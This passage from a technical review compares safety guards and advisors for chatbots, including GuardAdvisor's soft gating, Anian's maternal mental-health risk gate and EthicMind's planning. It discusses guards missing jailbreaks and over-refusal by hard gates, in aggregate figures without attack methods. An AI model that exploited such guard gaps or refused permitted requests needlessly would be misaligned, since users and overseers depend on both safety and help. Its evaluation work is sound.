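*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in guards that write their reasoning before the label. It distinguishes under-enforcement, where the reasoning identifies a danger but the label is "safe", from over-enforcement, where the reasoning finds nothing wrong but the label is "unsafe". A guard with ordinary supervised training made both errors, so moving GuardAdvisor's label to the end would not be enough to prevent contradictions. Both errors were less common in a guard trained only on examples whose reasoning applied the policy correctly and led to the label.

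An explanation can also agree with a correct label and still be wrong. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026), which tests guards for images and text, reports that models often recognise harmful content but attribute the harm to the wrong target or category. GuardAdvisor is exposed to this error because it names the risk only in its explanation. The judge in the final evaluation receives the reference explanation, but its instructions require only a correct label and an explanation that fits it. An answer that calls a privacy violation a jailbreak could therefore pass, and the dialogue model would get a warning about the wrong risk.

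### Detection, and the queries that get no warning

GuardAdvisor correctly classified 95.08% of harmless and 85.95% of harmful queries in the test set, making it about as accurate overall as WildGuard and Granite Guardian, two established open classifiers.

| Model, from highest to lowest average | Harmless queries | Harmful queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 87.4% | 91.4% |
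| Granite Guardian | 92.1% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| GuardAdvisor | 95.1% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| WildGuard | 91.7% | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.3% | 80.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.4% | 94.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.1% | 96.1% | 76.6% |

GuardAdvisor, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a harder task than the other four, because they had to write an explanation as well as give a label. But GuardAdvisor had trained on material from several of the collections that supplied test queries. WildGuard had a similar advantage, because 1,725 of the harmless test queries come from its own benchmark. WildGuard is also no longer the best guard of its size. Wang and colleagues compared guards on five sets of prompts using F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms. WildGuard averaged 77.68, against 80.82 for GuardReasoner, a newer guard that writes out its reasoning, and 81.58 for ConsisGuard.

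GuardAdvisor's errors on harmful queries matter most when it labels the queries harmless. The system then forwards them without a note, and the reply depends entirely on the dialogue model's safety training. Many dialogue models would refuse an openly dangerous request anyway, but a jailbreak that gets past GuardAdvisor may well get past the dialogue model too. A hard gate using the same labels would let the same queries through, so soft gating is no worse in this respect. The two designs differ in how they handle the queries GuardAdvisor flags.

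### Advice that made replies worse

To test whether the notes improve replies, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer queries with and without advice and asked a language model to pick the better reply. The advice came from GuardAdvisor, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. Each cell below gives the share of comparisons won by the reply with advice, then the share won by the reply without it. The rest were ties.

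| Source of the advice | Noisy text (robustness) | Limits of the model (honesty) |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.11% to 34.29% | 68.79% to 28.03% |
| GPT-4o | 39.48% to 59.08% | 54.47% to 44.14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.11% to 52.16% | 64.02% to 33.60% |

GuardAdvisor's notes helped with both kinds of query, but GPT-4o's notes on noisy text made the replies worse. The percentages for noisy text fit a sample of 347 queries, in which case GPT-4o's advice would have lost 205 comparisons and won 137. If wins and losses were equally likely, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.0003 (sign test). GPT-4o-mini's advice lost by less, 181 to 160, which could easily be chance.

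GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy in the detection test but gave the worst advice on noisy text. A developer who chose an advisor by its detection scores, or by reading a few sensible-looking notes, could end up with a worse chatbot than before. Huang and colleagues do not explain the result. One possible explanation is that GuardAdvisor had learned to include a cleaned-up version of the query, while a note that only describes the typos adds text without helping the dialogue model read the query.

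The honesty result is harder to interpret than the one for noisy text. The honesty judge's instructions ranked an accurate account of the model's limitations above a solution to the user's problem. The notes point out those limitations, so a win partly means that the dialogue model repeated the note. For noisy text, the judge decided which reply better answered the question, which is closer to what a user wants.

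Untrained advice caused a similar loss in a tax experiment, but training the advisor avoided it. In *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a small model commented on GPT-4.1 mini's first attempt at a tax calculation, and GPT-4.1 mini then revised it. Comments from an untrained advisor lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. After training, the same advisor raised it to 76.8%. The test had only 25 problems, but the trained advisor also raised the accuracy of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 67.2% to 85.6%.

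The main difference from GuardAdvisor is in the reward. If $m$ is the advice, $m^*$ a reference explanation and $f(m, x)$ the dialogue model's reply, the two rewards are

$$R_{\text{GuardAdvisor}} = \text{judge}(m, m^*), \qquad R_{\text{Asawa}} = \text{score}(f(m, x)).$$

Asawa and colleagues reward advice, however it is worded, if it leads to a correct answer. GuardAdvisor's training rewards output that resembles what DeepSeek-R1 wrote, and it includes no replies. GuardAdvisor's notes did improve replies in the test, but the training doesn't reward that improvement. A safety advisor could be rewarded for the replies its advice leads to if its developers could reliably score them for both safety and helpfulness.

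Feedback on a mistake the model has already made may be easier to use than a general warning. In *DynaGuard* (2025), Ministral-8B, a small open model, was given a guard's explanation of which instructions its reply had broken, then generated a new reply. Its accuracy on a benchmark of precise instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%.

### The cost of generating a reply twice

Huang and colleagues estimate that GuardAdvisor adds about 2% to 10% to the time a reply takes. Their figures follow from a simple formula. Let $p$ be the share of queries that are harmful, $t_s$ and $t_h$ the average time for a reply to a harmless and a harmful query, and $g$ the time GuardAdvisor needs. Then

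$$T_{\text{without}} = (1-p)\,t_s + p\,t_h, \qquad T_{\text{with}} = T_{\text{without}} + g + p\,t_h.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $t_s$ was 842.1 ms, $t_h$ was 442.9 ms and $g$ was 22.1 ms. The delay is 2.67% if one query in a thousand is harmful and 8.27% if one in ten is. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corresponding delays are 2.26% and 10.14%.

The last term counts a second reply for each harmful query. But if GuardAdvisor runs first, as its instructions describe, the dialogue model needs to reply only once. A second reply is necessary only in a faster variant, where the dialogue model starts writing while GuardAdvisor is still checking. If GuardAdvisor flags the query, the system interrupts the reply and starts again with the explanation included. Queries that aren't flagged are not delayed, and the others wait about 22 milliseconds longer than they would without a check. The system has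 to hold back the first words until the label arrives, or a user could see the start of a reply that then disappears.

For these reasons the published delays look too high, but they could instead be too low because the formula counts second replies only for harmful queries. Notes on honesty and noisy text also send a query back to the dialogue model. If one query in ten were harmless but full of typos, the second replies would add about 84 milliseconds to Llama's average, and the total delay would be nearly 13% even with hardly any harmful queries. Second replies triggered by false alarms would add more delay.

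The figure of 22.1 milliseconds is also suspiciously low. GuardAdvisor is a retrained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which took 1,010.6 milliseconds on average to answer a harmless query. A model of the same size is unlikely to write an explanation about 45 times faster. Perhaps the figure covers only the label, or the hardware was processing many queries at once. If a full explanation took 200 milliseconds, running GuardAdvisor first would delay Llama's replies by about 24%.

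### Over-refusal and harmful requests

Huang and colleagues conclude that their system keeps replies safe and reduces over-refusal, but they did not measure either effect in the replies. The accuracy figures are for GuardAdvisor's labels, and the comparisons with GPT-4o-mini used only harmless queries and did not count refusals.

The evidence on over-refusal is two worked examples, a request for a steamy story set on a train and a factual question about sex. A hard gate refuses both. The dialogue model responds in much the same way with or without the advice. It answers the factual question, and it declines to write the explicit part of the story but offers a romantic scene instead. The examples illustrate why a soft gate is better than a hard gate that raises a false alarm, but they do not show that the advice itself prevented a refusal.

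For harmful requests the appendix offers a mathematical argument. Let $\beta$ be the largest probability that the dialogue model gives an unsafe reply to a flagged harmful query despite the warning. A hard gate would have blocked that reply, so the expected risk $R$ satisfies

$$R_{\text{advisor}} \leq R_{\text{hard gate}} + \beta.$$

The bound is correct, but it is reassuring only if $\beta$ is small, and the team never measures $\beta$. They argue that a specific explanation makes the dialogue model more likely to begin with a refusal, and that $\beta$ becomes zero if the system forces the model to do so. But forcing a refusal whenever GuardAdvisor reports harm makes the system a hard gate, with all the over-refusal the design was supposed to avoid. They also rely on a theorem that extra information cannot hurt a decision. The theorem assumes that the model makes the best possible use of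 the information, and GPT-4o-mini's replies to noisy text show that real models may not. The proof also treats a canned refusal as having no risk, which the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed about their mental health would dispute.

Measuring $\beta$ would have been fairly easy. If $\hat\beta$ is the observed share of unsafe replies to $N$ flagged harmful queries, the appendix gives the bound

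$$\beta \leq \hat\beta + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. GuardAdvisor correctly flagged about 2,600 harmful queries in the test set. With $\delta = 0.05$, having the dialogue model answer them would have placed $\beta$ no more than 2.7 percentage points above the observed rate.

An earlier advisor did receive this kind of test. *Look Before You Leap* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained GuidelineLLM to write a few safety guidelines for every query, including harmless ones, so it has no label that could leave a query without a warning. The paper measured how often jailbreaks succeeded against three dialogue models. On a sample of 400 harmless queries, it also measured how often the models wrongly refused or gave barely helpful answers.

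| Dialogue model | Successful jailbreaks, without and with guidelines | False refusals, without and with guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 19.3% → 1.5% | 1.8% → 7.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 63.2% → 9.0% | 2.9% → 4.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 61.5% → 11.6% | 1.3% → 1.8% |

Zhang and colleagues report that successful jailbreaks fell by an average of 34.17 points, but their average for unprotected Vicuna-13B (42.10%) does not match the five results behind it, which average 61.48%. Using 61.48%, the overall fall is about 40.6 points. These results are good evidence that written warnings can make replies to harmful requests safer. However, the models date from 2023, and models that already refuse most jailbreaks have less to gain. The guidelines also made Llama2's replies to harmless queries less helpful, by more than the false refusals show. The judge rated 91.6% of these replies very helpful without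 the guidelines and 71.0% with them.

Results with newer models are less encouraging, although they concern agents that carry out tasks on a computer rather than chatbots. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could consult a prediction of what their next action would lead to. On a 100-point scale of compliance with safety rules, this optional advice changed the scores of four models by −3.4, −1.9, +0.6 and +2.6. Blocking actions with a bad prediction until the agent revised them raised all four scores, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, though neither method helped consistently in simulated household tasks. The agents asked for a prediction in only 25% to 47% of cases, so this is a less direct test of advice than one using GuardAdvisor, whose notes always reach the dialogue model. When the agents did ask, they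 changed their action about nine times in ten, but Zhao and colleagues counted at most a fifth of the cases they assessed as safety improvements.

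## Anian: the highest risk level decides whether the model may reply freely

Anian is a prototype backend for supporting people who are pregnant or have recently given birth. It can hold a supportive conversation in Chinese and suggest mindfulness exercises. When it detects a serious risk, it stops the dialogue model from replying freely and shows the user a fixed text, whereas EmoGuard or GuardAdvisor would pass the model a warning. Wang, Wang and Li (2026), in *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support*, argue that in this setting, establishing when a model should not write is as important as helping it write well. Two of the three work at RYTECH, a company in Wuhan that is developing Anian and may commercialise it.

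### Four layers of labels

Anian describes each message in four layers:

| Layer | Possible outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 7 labels | "I am not a good mother": guilt or shame |
| Psychosocial theme | 10 labels | "I am carrying this alone": isolation |
| Safety level | None, low, moderate, high | "I feel I may lose control": moderate |
| Support route | 8 routes | Self-blame: a self-compassion recording |

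The emotion and theme layers are classifiers built on BERT, a small language model that developers often adapt to label text. They can give one message several labels. A similar classifier picks a single route, such as a breathing exercise for worry or a short sleep practice for insomnia.

The safety layer consists mainly of rules and runs before the other layers. The rules rate talk of suicide, self-harm or hurting the baby as high risk, and remarks about disappearing or life having no meaning as moderate risk. Other rules prevent false alarms by discounting slang, denials ("no suicidal thoughts") and reports about other people. A moderate or high risk level overrides the classifier's choice of route.

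Users can also speak to Anian. An external speech service then supplies a transcript for the four layers, a description of the tone of voice, and a safety level of its own. Wang and colleagues do not explain how the service determines this level.

### Taking the higher of two levels

Anian compares the safety level from the text with the one from the voice and keeps the higher:

$$S_{\text{fusion}} = \max(S_{\text{local}}, S_{\text{external}}), \qquad \text{high} > \text{moderate} > \text{low} > \text{none} > \text{unknown}.$$

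The signal $S_{\text{local}}$ comes from the user's words, and $S_{\text{external}}$ comes from the speech service. "Unknown" means that a signal is missing. If the highest risk level is moderate or high, the user gets the fixed text instead of a free reply from the model.

| Case | Text | Voice | Result | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming text, calm voice | High | None | High | Fixed text |
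| Harmless text, alarming voice | None | High | High | Fixed text |
| Alarming text, voice signal missing | High | Unknown | High | Fixed text |
| Harmless text, voice signal missing | None | Unknown | None | Ordinary |
| Both signals missing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ordinary |

In the first case, a woman says in a steady voice that she doesn't want to live, and her calm tone cannot lower the level set by her words. Wang and colleagues chose the rule because averaging or majority voting could cancel out a rare but critical signal. If the levels were numbered from 1 (none) to 4 (high), the average here would be 2.5, which is below moderate, and the model could reply freely.

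Research on voices supports this choice, because neither of the two studies below would justify letting a calm voice overrule a statement about suicide. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* (Su, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 164 calls to a Chinese hotline. Its best model, which used only the sound of the voice, missed 24% of the high-risk clips. The test was hard because every clip came from a caller talking about suicide, and the model had to pick out those in the most immediate danger. *Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 248 patients with depression and found that their words were a better guide to risk than their voices. When comparing a randomly chosen high-risk patient with a randomly chosen low-risk one, the word-based model gave the high-risk patient the higher score 69%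 of the time, against 60% for the sound-based model and 50% for guessing.

In the second case, a woman says she feels a bit tired, but the speech service rates her voice as high risk. It may have picked up distress that her words didn't show, or she may have a cold. Anian has no step to check which is true, so she gets the fixed text either way. Su and colleagues' figures imply that about a third of their model's alarms were false, and the share would be higher among ordinary users, because few of them are in immediate danger.

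The rule has two weaknesses even when both signals are present. It cannot add up weak evidence, because two low levels give a low result. It also runs after the text filters, which can lower a level. If a woman describes her own thoughts as a friend's, the filter for reports about other people may set $S_{\text{local}}$ to none, and only an alarming voice could then stop the model from replying freely.

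### A missing signal counts as a reassuring one

Because "unknown" is at the bottom of the order, $\max(S_{\text{local}}, \text{unknown}) = S_{\text{local}}$, so a missing voice signal can never raise the level. It affects the gate the same way as a voice that the service has checked and found harmless.

The rule is cautious when two signals conflict, because it always acts on the worse one, but it is permissive when an analyser fails. Suppose the speech service detected 76% of high-risk messages, as Su and colleagues' model did with their clips, and did so equally well whether or not the text rules had caught them. Then 24% of the high-risk spoken messages that the text rules missed would get past the gate while the service was working, and all of them would if it failed.

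Blocking every message with an unknown signal would prevent Anian from ever replying freely to typed messages, which have no voice to analyse. But the published algorithm gives the same value to typed messages, which don't need the signal, and to spoken messages whose analysis failed. A developer could distinguish the two cases and have Anian ask the user to repeat or type the message when the analysis fails.

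The fused level also doesn't show when a check has failed. If the text level is none and the voice level is unknown, the fused level is none, the same as when both checks find nothing. Anian records the evidence behind each decision, but the gate uses only the fused level. The content filter described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* also lets a request through when the filter is down, but the response then includes an error message that the contents were not filtered. An application can check for this message and treat an unfiltered reply differently from one that passed the filter.

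The transcript and the voice level also come from the same speech service, so one fault could affect both. A complete failure would be obvious, since Anian would have no words to answer. A poor transcript is more dangerous, because the alarming phrase may never reach the text rules. *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* reported in 2020 that software got 25% of words wrong overall and 34% in sentences about harm. Speech recognition has improved since then, but Wang and colleagues have not yet systematically tested Anian with crying, quiet speech, background noise or regional accents.

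### Fixed text at moderate and high risk

At moderate risk, the fixed text recommends contacting a trusted person or a professional. At high risk, it strongly urges the user to get help and points to emergency resources. Anian also blocks the ordinary spoken version of a reply. This hard gating applies only above a set level. Below that level, the model can still respond to everyday worry or low mood, although Wang and colleagues do not specify what information it receives about the chosen route.

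A fixed reply prevents the dialogue model from ignoring or misreading a warning, so a flagged message gets a safe reply as long as the fixed text is safe. Free replies to flagged messages may be unreliable. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* reports that even when chatbots detected a crisis, raters judged more than 38% of the replies unhelpful or misleading, although much of that evidence concerns older models.

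But replying with a fixed text prevents the model from checking what the user meant, which is a serious drawback for new parents. Anian rates "I fear hurting the baby" as high risk. According to *Maternal unwanted and intrusive thoughts of infant-related harm, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression*, half of all new mothers report unwanted thoughts of harming their baby on purpose, and preliminary evidence suggests that these thoughts do not make harm more likely. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline* advises clinicians to assess such thoughts fully before involving child protection. It adds that clinicians can tell the mother how common the thoughts are, because many women hide them out of shame or fear of losing the child.

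A mother who admits to such a thought and gets a list of emergency resources could conclude that she was right to hide it. Her use of the word "fear" suggests that the thought is unwanted, but Anian puts fear of hurting the baby in its highest category. The guideline does distinguish mothers who express an intention to harm the baby, or are not distressed by the thought, from those with unwanted thoughts. In the first group, a calm tone is not a sign of safety, which also supports Anian's rule against letting tone lower the level. However, telling the two groups apart requires asking a question.

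*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small classifier flags possible risk and a larger model checks whether the danger is current or whether the user is exaggerating or describing the past. If the larger model confirms the risk, the system adds written instructions to the dialogue model's prompt on how to respond, including to ask for clarification first when the signs are ambiguous.

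Five psychologists rated conversations with simulated patients, without knowing which ones had used the safety system. With the system, the estimated probability of a proper safety response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. This is fairly good evidence that guidance can work even in a crisis, though most of the team works at Sword Health, which has an interest in the result. The study compared guidance with no safety system, so it cannot establish whether guidance is better than a fixed text. About one response in eight still fell short, and developers who choose a fixed text do so to avoid such failures.

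That choice makes the wording of the text very important, and independent experts have not yet reviewed Anian's. A fixed text can do more than list phone numbers. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses if-then rules to address whatever keeps a person from contacting a crisis service. Anian urges the user to find human help, but its published algorithm has no step that alerts staff. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes the ideal approach to a crisis as one in which clinicians or trained staff review conversations.

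The algorithm also assesses each message separately. If a woman writes that she doesn't want to live and then apologises for being dramatic, her second message could allow the model to reply freely again. Areias and colleagues' system keeps its guidance in force over several turns while the risk continues. Wang and colleagues say the problems they still have to test include risk that builds up over a conversation.

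### A perfect score on 233 items

Wang and colleagues tested the safety rules on 233 prepared messages, including direct statements about suicide, fears of hurting the baby, loss of control, and harmless Chinese expressions that contain alarming words. The rules gave the expected answer every time. But they were written to cover most of these categories, so the perfect score mainly confirms that they work as intended. A perfect score on 233 high-risk messages drawn at random from real users would still be compatible with missing up to 1.3% of such messages (one-sided 95% bound), and prepared messages do not support even that estimate. Areias and colleagues compared their system's detections with the psychologists' judgements and found that it caught 92% of risky conversations.

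Anian's rules would probably not flag the man in the invented example. None of the published categories covers giving away possessions or stopping a medicine, and his message is typed, so the voice level is unknown. The emotion classifier might label him calm or relieved, which usually leads to a light check-in. Anian is not meant for him, but a new mother could write much the same message.

### What the emotion scores hide

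For the emotion layer, Wang and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 0.96 and a macro-F1 of 0.68. Both summarise F1, the score that falls with misses and false alarms, but they weight the labels differently. If label $c$ has $TP_c$ correct detections, $FP_c$ false alarms and $FN_c$ misses, then over the seven emotions

$$F1_{\text{micro}} = \frac{2\sum_c TP_c}{2\sum_c TP_c + \sum_c FP_c + \sum_c FN_c}, \qquad F1_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{c=1}^{7} \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}.$$

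Micro-F1 pools all the detections, so common labels dominate it, while macro-F1 gives each label the same weight. A large gap means the classifier does well on common emotions and much worse on some rare ones. A macro-F1 of 0.68 could arise if five emotions scored 0.956 and the other two scored zero, or if one scored 0.98 and the other six averaged 0.63.

Wang and colleagues do not publish scores for each emotion, so it is unclear which ones the classifier identifies poorly. If guilt and shame are among them, Anian will often fail to offer the self-compassion exercise to the mothers it is meant for. This error is less serious than missing a crisis, because the emotion label does not directly set the safety level. The gaps are smaller for themes (0.91 against 0.81) and routes (0.97 against 0.84).

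Even the high scores are partly circular, because some of the labels came from Anian's own rules or from automatic tools, though others came with the data. A classifier trained and tested on rule-based or automatic labels can score well by imitating the rules or tools, including their mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and have not yet completed an independent set of human labels. The data are about 858,000 records from public collections, including everyday conversations, social-media posts and performed dialogue, but no clinical interviews with new or expectant parents.

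Anian has not been tested with real users, and its planned ablation has not been run. The ablation will compare the text model, the rules and the voice signal, alone and together, and will include a version without the gate. No one has yet measured whether the voice signal catches anything that the text rules miss, or how often it blocks a harmless conversation.

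## EthicMind and PsychēChat: planning the reply or reviewing the draft

EthicMind and PsychēChat let the dialogue model answer even a worrying message, whereas Anian would switch to a fixed text. Both add a stage between the analysis and the reply. EthicMind writes a strategy before the dialogue model starts. PsychēChat has the model write a draft, predicts how the user might react, and has the model rewrite the draft if any predicted reaction looks dangerous.

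### Rules of thumb and if-then guidelines

Researchers were already giving dialogue models written rules in 2022. For *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected about 58,000 conversations in which GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote objectionable messages and crowdworkers wrote constructive replies. The workers based their replies on rules of thumb, which were one-sentence judgements such as "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun". The team then trained a model, Canary, to generate a safety label and matching rules together, and added its rules to GPT-3's prompt. In 600 test conversations that Canary had flagged, human judges preferred replies generated with the rules about two to three times as often as those generated without them. The test favoured Canary because it had been trained on the same collection. Canary also sometimes produced irrelevant rules or flagged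 harmless chat.

*Dialguide* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used guidelines of the form "if x, then y", where x describes the situation and y describes what the reply should contain. Unlike a rule of thumb, such a guideline specifies when it applies. For a model with no training on such guidelines, adding them raised the share of replies that people rated safe from 83.0% to 89.3%. Among models trained on similar safety conversations, the guidelines made almost no difference (93.0% with them, 92.3% without).

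### EthicMind's three outputs

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ETHICMIND*, use one language model in three roles, with no extra training. As the analyser, it reads the conversation and returns three things:

- a risk category, which is one of serious illegal conduct, ethical violations, moral dilemmas, social misconduct, potentially harmful behaviours and benign conversation
- a description of the user's emotion in at most five words
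- up to three rules of thumb of at most 15 words each

As the planner, the model turns these into a response strategy. For the user's first message it picks from three strategies attached to the category. For a moral dilemma, one of them is to outline the pros and cons. For later messages it writes a strategy of its own, so the approach can change as the conversation does. As the generator, it writes the reply. If $c$, $e$ and $r$ are the category, emotion and rules for conversation $x$, and $z$ is the strategy, then

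$$(c, e, r) = a(x), \qquad z = P(x, c, e, r), \qquad y = f(z, c, e, r, x).$$

The generator receives the analyser's outputs as well as the strategy, so it can still use a finding that the planner missed. EmoGuard's characters receive only the Manager's summary, so they cannot recover anything it leaves out.

In the published example, a user jokes about school shootings. The analyser returns "social misconduct", the emotion "mocking" and rules such as "It is wrong to joke about shootings". The strategy is "light correction", and the chatbot gently objects and suggests another subject. When the user adds that the victims deserve ridicule, the strategy becomes "firm correction" and the reply is sterner. The planner's prompt asks for a short description of how each strategy applies, but the strategies here are only two words long, and the rules contain most of what the generator needs to know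 about this conversation.

### Emotion as text, and one analyser for everything

The category has to come from a fixed list because the planner uses it to look up strategies. The planner does not use emotion this way, and a fixed list would force the analyser to choose one label for a user who is, in one of Deng and colleagues' examples, "ashamed but defensive". Shame suggests reassurance, while defensiveness suggests that the user will resist a lecture. Without a fixed list, however, the analyser may include a judgement in its description. For the remark about ridiculing the victims, it gave the user's emotion as "disturbingly dismissive", which describes how the message sounds to someone else, not what the user feels.

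Producing all three outputs in one pass takes a single call to the model and lets it relate them to each other, for example by taking account of the user's shame in a rule about honesty. It also avoids incompatible findings from separate analysers. But no second analyser checks the result, so if the analyser misreads the conversation, the category, emotion and rules may all be wrong in the same way. A wrong category could also distort the emotion and rules that come after it, as Wei and colleagues warned. Deng and colleagues did not compare the joint analyser with separate ones.

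In the invented example, EthicMind would probably classify the man's message as potentially harmful behaviour, a category its prompt illustrates with procrastination and excessive drinking. The strategies for this category include motivational goal framing and stepwise coping, neither of which suits someone who may be planning suicide. None of EthicMind's six categories is for a medical or suicidal emergency, whereas ProsocialDialog had a separate label for medical problems and imminent danger, where a person should step in. The free-text emotion might be more useful here. "Calm but suspicious of his tablets" slightly exceeds the length limit, but a shorter version would preserve a combination that the separate scores for calm and false belief do not show.

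### How much EthicMind improved the replies

Deng and colleagues tested EthicMind on 298 conversations from ProsocialDialog, about 50 in each risk category. A simulated user kept the meaning of the original user's messages but rephrased them to fit the new replies. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy, and specificity and engagement. Three people also compared whole conversations without knowing which system produced each one. The plain models used for comparison had a short instruction to be empathetic and safe.

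| Model | Average score from GPT-4o, plain → EthicMind | Average score from Claude, plain → EthicMind | People preferring EthicMind / plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.37 → 7.53 | 6.41 → 6.50 | 53% / 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.68 → 7.82 | 7.04 → 7.18 | 68% / 25% |
| GPT-4o | 7.60 → 7.90 | 6.88 → 7.22 | 70% / 20% |

The score gains are small, but the human preferences are clear for the two stronger models. Even for Llama-3-8B, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the 157 wins against 119 losses ($p \approx 0.03$ by a sign test). All EthicMind versions also scored higher than COSMO-3B, a chatbot trained for prosocial replies, and Emotional-LLaMA-8B, one trained for emotional replies.

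The test cannot show whether better replies lead to better outcomes, because the simulated user follows a script whatever the chatbot says. In one conversation, the user wants to report his former stepdaughter to the police because he is tired of her. Deng and colleagues print six versions of this conversation, each with a different chatbot, and in all of them he ends by saying he will report her.

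The ablation is more informative than the overall scores. The table gives GPT-4o's scores for ethical guidance and then empathy.

| Version | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 6.83 / 6.99 | 6.84 / 7.08 | 6.56 / 6.89 |
| Complete EthicMind | 7.31 / 7.35 | 7.03 / 7.45 | 6.67 / 7.31 |
| Without emotion | 6.98 / 6.98 | 7.06 / 7.00 | 6.57 / 6.82 |
| Without rules of thumb | 6.82 / 7.32 | 6.58 / 7.64 | 5.92 / 7.46 |
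| Without planner | 6.95 / 7.27 | 6.94 / 7.48 | 6.54 / 7.14 |

Without the emotion output, EthicMind was no more empathetic than the plain model. When the rules were removed instead, its ethical guidance was no better than the plain model's, and on both Llama models it was clearly worse. Information about the user's feelings seems to make these models more accommodating, and the rules correct for this, though both Llama models were more empathetic without them. This is fairly good evidence for giving the dialogue model both the emotion output and the rules, because adding only an emotion analyser might make the chatbot kinder but less willing to object.

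The ablation also suggests that EthicMind's higher scores in the main comparison are not only due to its generator's prompt. That prompt is much more detailed than the plain models' prompts and includes an instruction to mention details from the user's latest message, which could have raised the scores without any analysis. But the reduced versions presumably keep most of the prompt, and they still lose the gain in empathy or ethical guidance.

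The evidence for the planner is weaker. Deng and colleagues write that removing it caused the largest and most widespread drops, but their figures support this only for Llama-3-8B. For the other two models, removing emotion lowered the average score more than removing the planner did. The planner raised the average by 0.05 to 0.16 points, and the human judges did not compare versions with and without it.

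With Llama-3-8B, EthicMind also did slightly worse than the plain model in some of the milder categories. The average score fell from 7.59 to 7.33 for benign conversations and from 7.84 to 7.74 for potentially harmful behaviours. With GPT-4o, it rose in all six categories. Each average covers only about 50 conversations. EthicMind also used more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), with about 1,571 per turn for GPT-4o, against 205 for the plain model. Deng and colleagues suggest running the full system only for riskier messages, which would save money and avoid the lower scores in harmless chat, but this would require a way to identify those messages first.

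### PsychēChat's emotion module

*PsychēChat* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese-language counselling chatbot that follows emotion-focused therapy, which treats emotions as the main route to change. Its emotion module chooses one main emotion and up to two others from a psychological scheme with eight families of emotion, each at three strengths, such as annoyance, anger and rage. It then describes the emotion's cause, recent changes and overall trend. The chatbot stores these analyses for later turns.

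Changes in a user's emotions can be more informative than the latest emotion. In one example from PsychēChat, an unemployed user first asks whether he is a failure, then tells himself it may be temporary, and finally asks whether he is worth believing in. A counsellor who responded only to the self-doubt in the last message might offer encouragement, but the sequence suggests that consoling himself did not work and that he needs to feel valued. EthicMind has no memory of its earlier analyses, so its analyser would have to work out such a sequence again from the conversation.

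### Predicting the user's next message

The counsellor model drafts a reply using the emotion analysis. A second model, in the role of the user, then writes three messages that could come next. They can be normal replies, or they can show withdrawal, hurt or anger. A safety analyser checks the draft against each predicted message, looking for signs such as self-harm, psychiatric symptoms or escalating distress. If $v_j$ is 1 when the draft passes the check for message $j$ and 0 when it fails, the verdict on the whole draft is

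$$v = v_1 \times v_2 \times v_3.$$

One failure is therefore enough to reject the draft. This is as cautious as Anian's rule of taking the highest risk level, but a false alarm has milder consequences because it leads to another draft instead of a fixed text. But false alarms may be common. If the analyser wrongly failed 10% of harmless predictions, independently, it would reject $1 - 0.9^3 = 27\%$ of good drafts. Xia and colleagues do not report how often drafts fail or set a limit on the number of attempts.

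The predictions are most useful for catching replies that the user would dislike, and less useful for catching replies that are pleasant but dangerous. If the counsellor model congratulated the man in the invented example on finally feeling calm, the predicted next message would probably be grateful and contain nothing to alert the safety analyser. The analyser also reads the conversation itself, so it might still flag the tablets and the books.

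When a draft fails, the safety analyser must write two suggestions, one on how to comfort the user better and one on how to reduce the risk. For the man with the tablets, the first might be to acknowledge his relief and the second to ask why he is giving his books away. Because the suggestions are separate, the advice on comfort cannot displace the advice on safety, as it could when EmoGuard's Manager writes its summary. But the counsellor model must fit both into a reply of one or two sentences, and Xia and colleagues give no rule for which should come first. The same analyser writes both suggestions, so they should rarely contradict each other openly. It then checks the new draft in the same way as the old one.

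### Planning compared with reviewing

The main advantage of a review is that it examines the reply the user would see. EthicMind sends whatever the generator writes, even if the reply ignores the strategy. Gupta and colleagues had trained a model to check whether a reply follows a guideline, and a developer could add a similar check to a planner. Planning has the advantage that it can set the approach from the start instead of repairing a poor draft afterward.

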